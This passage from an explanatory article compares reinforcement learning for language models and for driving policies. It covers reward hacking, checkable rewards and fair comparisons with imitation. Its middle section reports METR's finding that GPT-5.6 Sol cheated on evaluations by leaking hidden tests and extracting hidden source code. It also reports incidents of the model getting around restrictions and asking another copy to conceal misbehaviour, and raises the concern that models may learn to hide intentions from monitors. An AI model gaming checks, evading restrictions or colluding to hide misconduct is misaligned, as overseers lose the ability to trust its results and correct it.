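For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d reaches 7.4. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not give a better result at the same distance.

This also helps explain why learned rewards are safer for choosing among a few paths than for long training. A policy that draws 64 independent paths and takes the best-scoring one reaches a divergence of log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, whereas reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit.

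DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning because its researchers had seen models exploit them. The last stage, which also trained for helpfulness, used preference rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 updates, because training longer with them led to reward hacking.

Checkable rewards have loopholes too, and agents that write and run code have many ways to find them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model submitted code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

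| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The result also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often cheating occurs. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.

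The policy of Sisask and colleagues that drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane exploited the same kind of gap between a rule and its check. That policy could only steer and change speed, but an agent with access to its test environment can tamper with the check itself, as if a car could edit the file that records its collisions. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get around restrictions and to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

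### Differences that affect training

| | Maths and coding problems | Agents using tools | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | Generating text and a quick check | Often a long run of real software | Simulation, plus rendering for cameras |
| Can software check success? | Usually | Often, with loopholes | Collisions yes, good driving only in part |
| Harm during exploration | Very little | Possible if the agent can reach real systems | None in simulation |
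| Length of task | Up to 65,536 tokens for R1-Zero | Up to many hours of human work | Seconds to a few kilometres |
| Reactions of others | None | Sometimes | Almost always |
| Coverage by demonstrations | Many worked solutions | Probably few complete records of long tasks | Plenty of ordinary driving, few crashes |

R1-Zero could learn from one reward at the end of an answer tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas a driving policy usually learns very little from a single reward at the end of a drive. The main reason is that R1-Zero's starting policy succeeded more often. If every question had the initial success rate of 15.6 per cent, 93 per cent of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. For the route with ten dangerous situations, fewer than 2 per cent of groups of 16 drives would contain a success. A driving policy therefore needs rewards along the way, shorter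 scenes or a better imitation stage.

Guo and colleagues write that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each solution took too long. Rendering similarly slows the training of camera-based driving policies. Guo and colleagues expected running the checks asynchronously to help, and AlpaGym also runs its rollouts asynchronously.

### Lessons in each direction

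The most useful lesson for driving is to make a fair comparison with imitation before crediting reinforcement learning for an improvement. Hou and colleagues reversed an accepted result by matching the amount of generated data, and bugs had distorted several other comparisons. Driving researchers can make the comparison fair by training the imitation policy on the same number of selected rollouts as the reinforcement learning policy.

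They can also use the test in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which counts the problems that the original model could solve but the trained model cannot. That paper covers one model family and two maths benchmarks, but the count needs no assumption about language. Success at the first attempt matters most for a car, because a car can't retry a junction. Manoeuvres lost in training still matter if the policy proposes many paths and a scorer chooses among them, or if further training has to build on those manoeuvres.

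An engineer can check a driving reward in almost the same way that DeepSeek checked test cases. DeepSeek's researchers discarded tests that correct programs failed and kept tests that caught faulty programs. The engineer can run recorded good drives and known bad ones through the reward, which is a larger version of the comparison that Knox and colleagues recommend.

Knox and colleagues' arithmetic for driving also applies to other agents. If completing a task earns 1 point and damaging a user's files loses 10, a shortcut that raises the success rate by 20 percentage points increases the average score as long as it causes damage less than 2 per cent of the time. Developers can calculate this threshold before training. Driving researchers also have long experience of training policies in the states those policies reach themselves, and the theory of Ross and colleagues covers language models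 as well as cars.

The advice to keep some measures out of a driving reward has a counterpart in language models. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less overt misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to evade detection. A driving policy that outputs steering and speed can also exploit a faulty measure, but nothing in the driving experiments suggests that it tries to hide this.

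Two other popular inferences rest on analogy alone. Reinforcement learning improved a language model's navigation in unfamiliar cities, but this is not evidence that it will help a car there, because the model never had to deal with traffic. The finding that small language models forget less under reinforcement learning doesn't show that a driving policy will keep its human habits. A driving team has to measure those habits before and after training.
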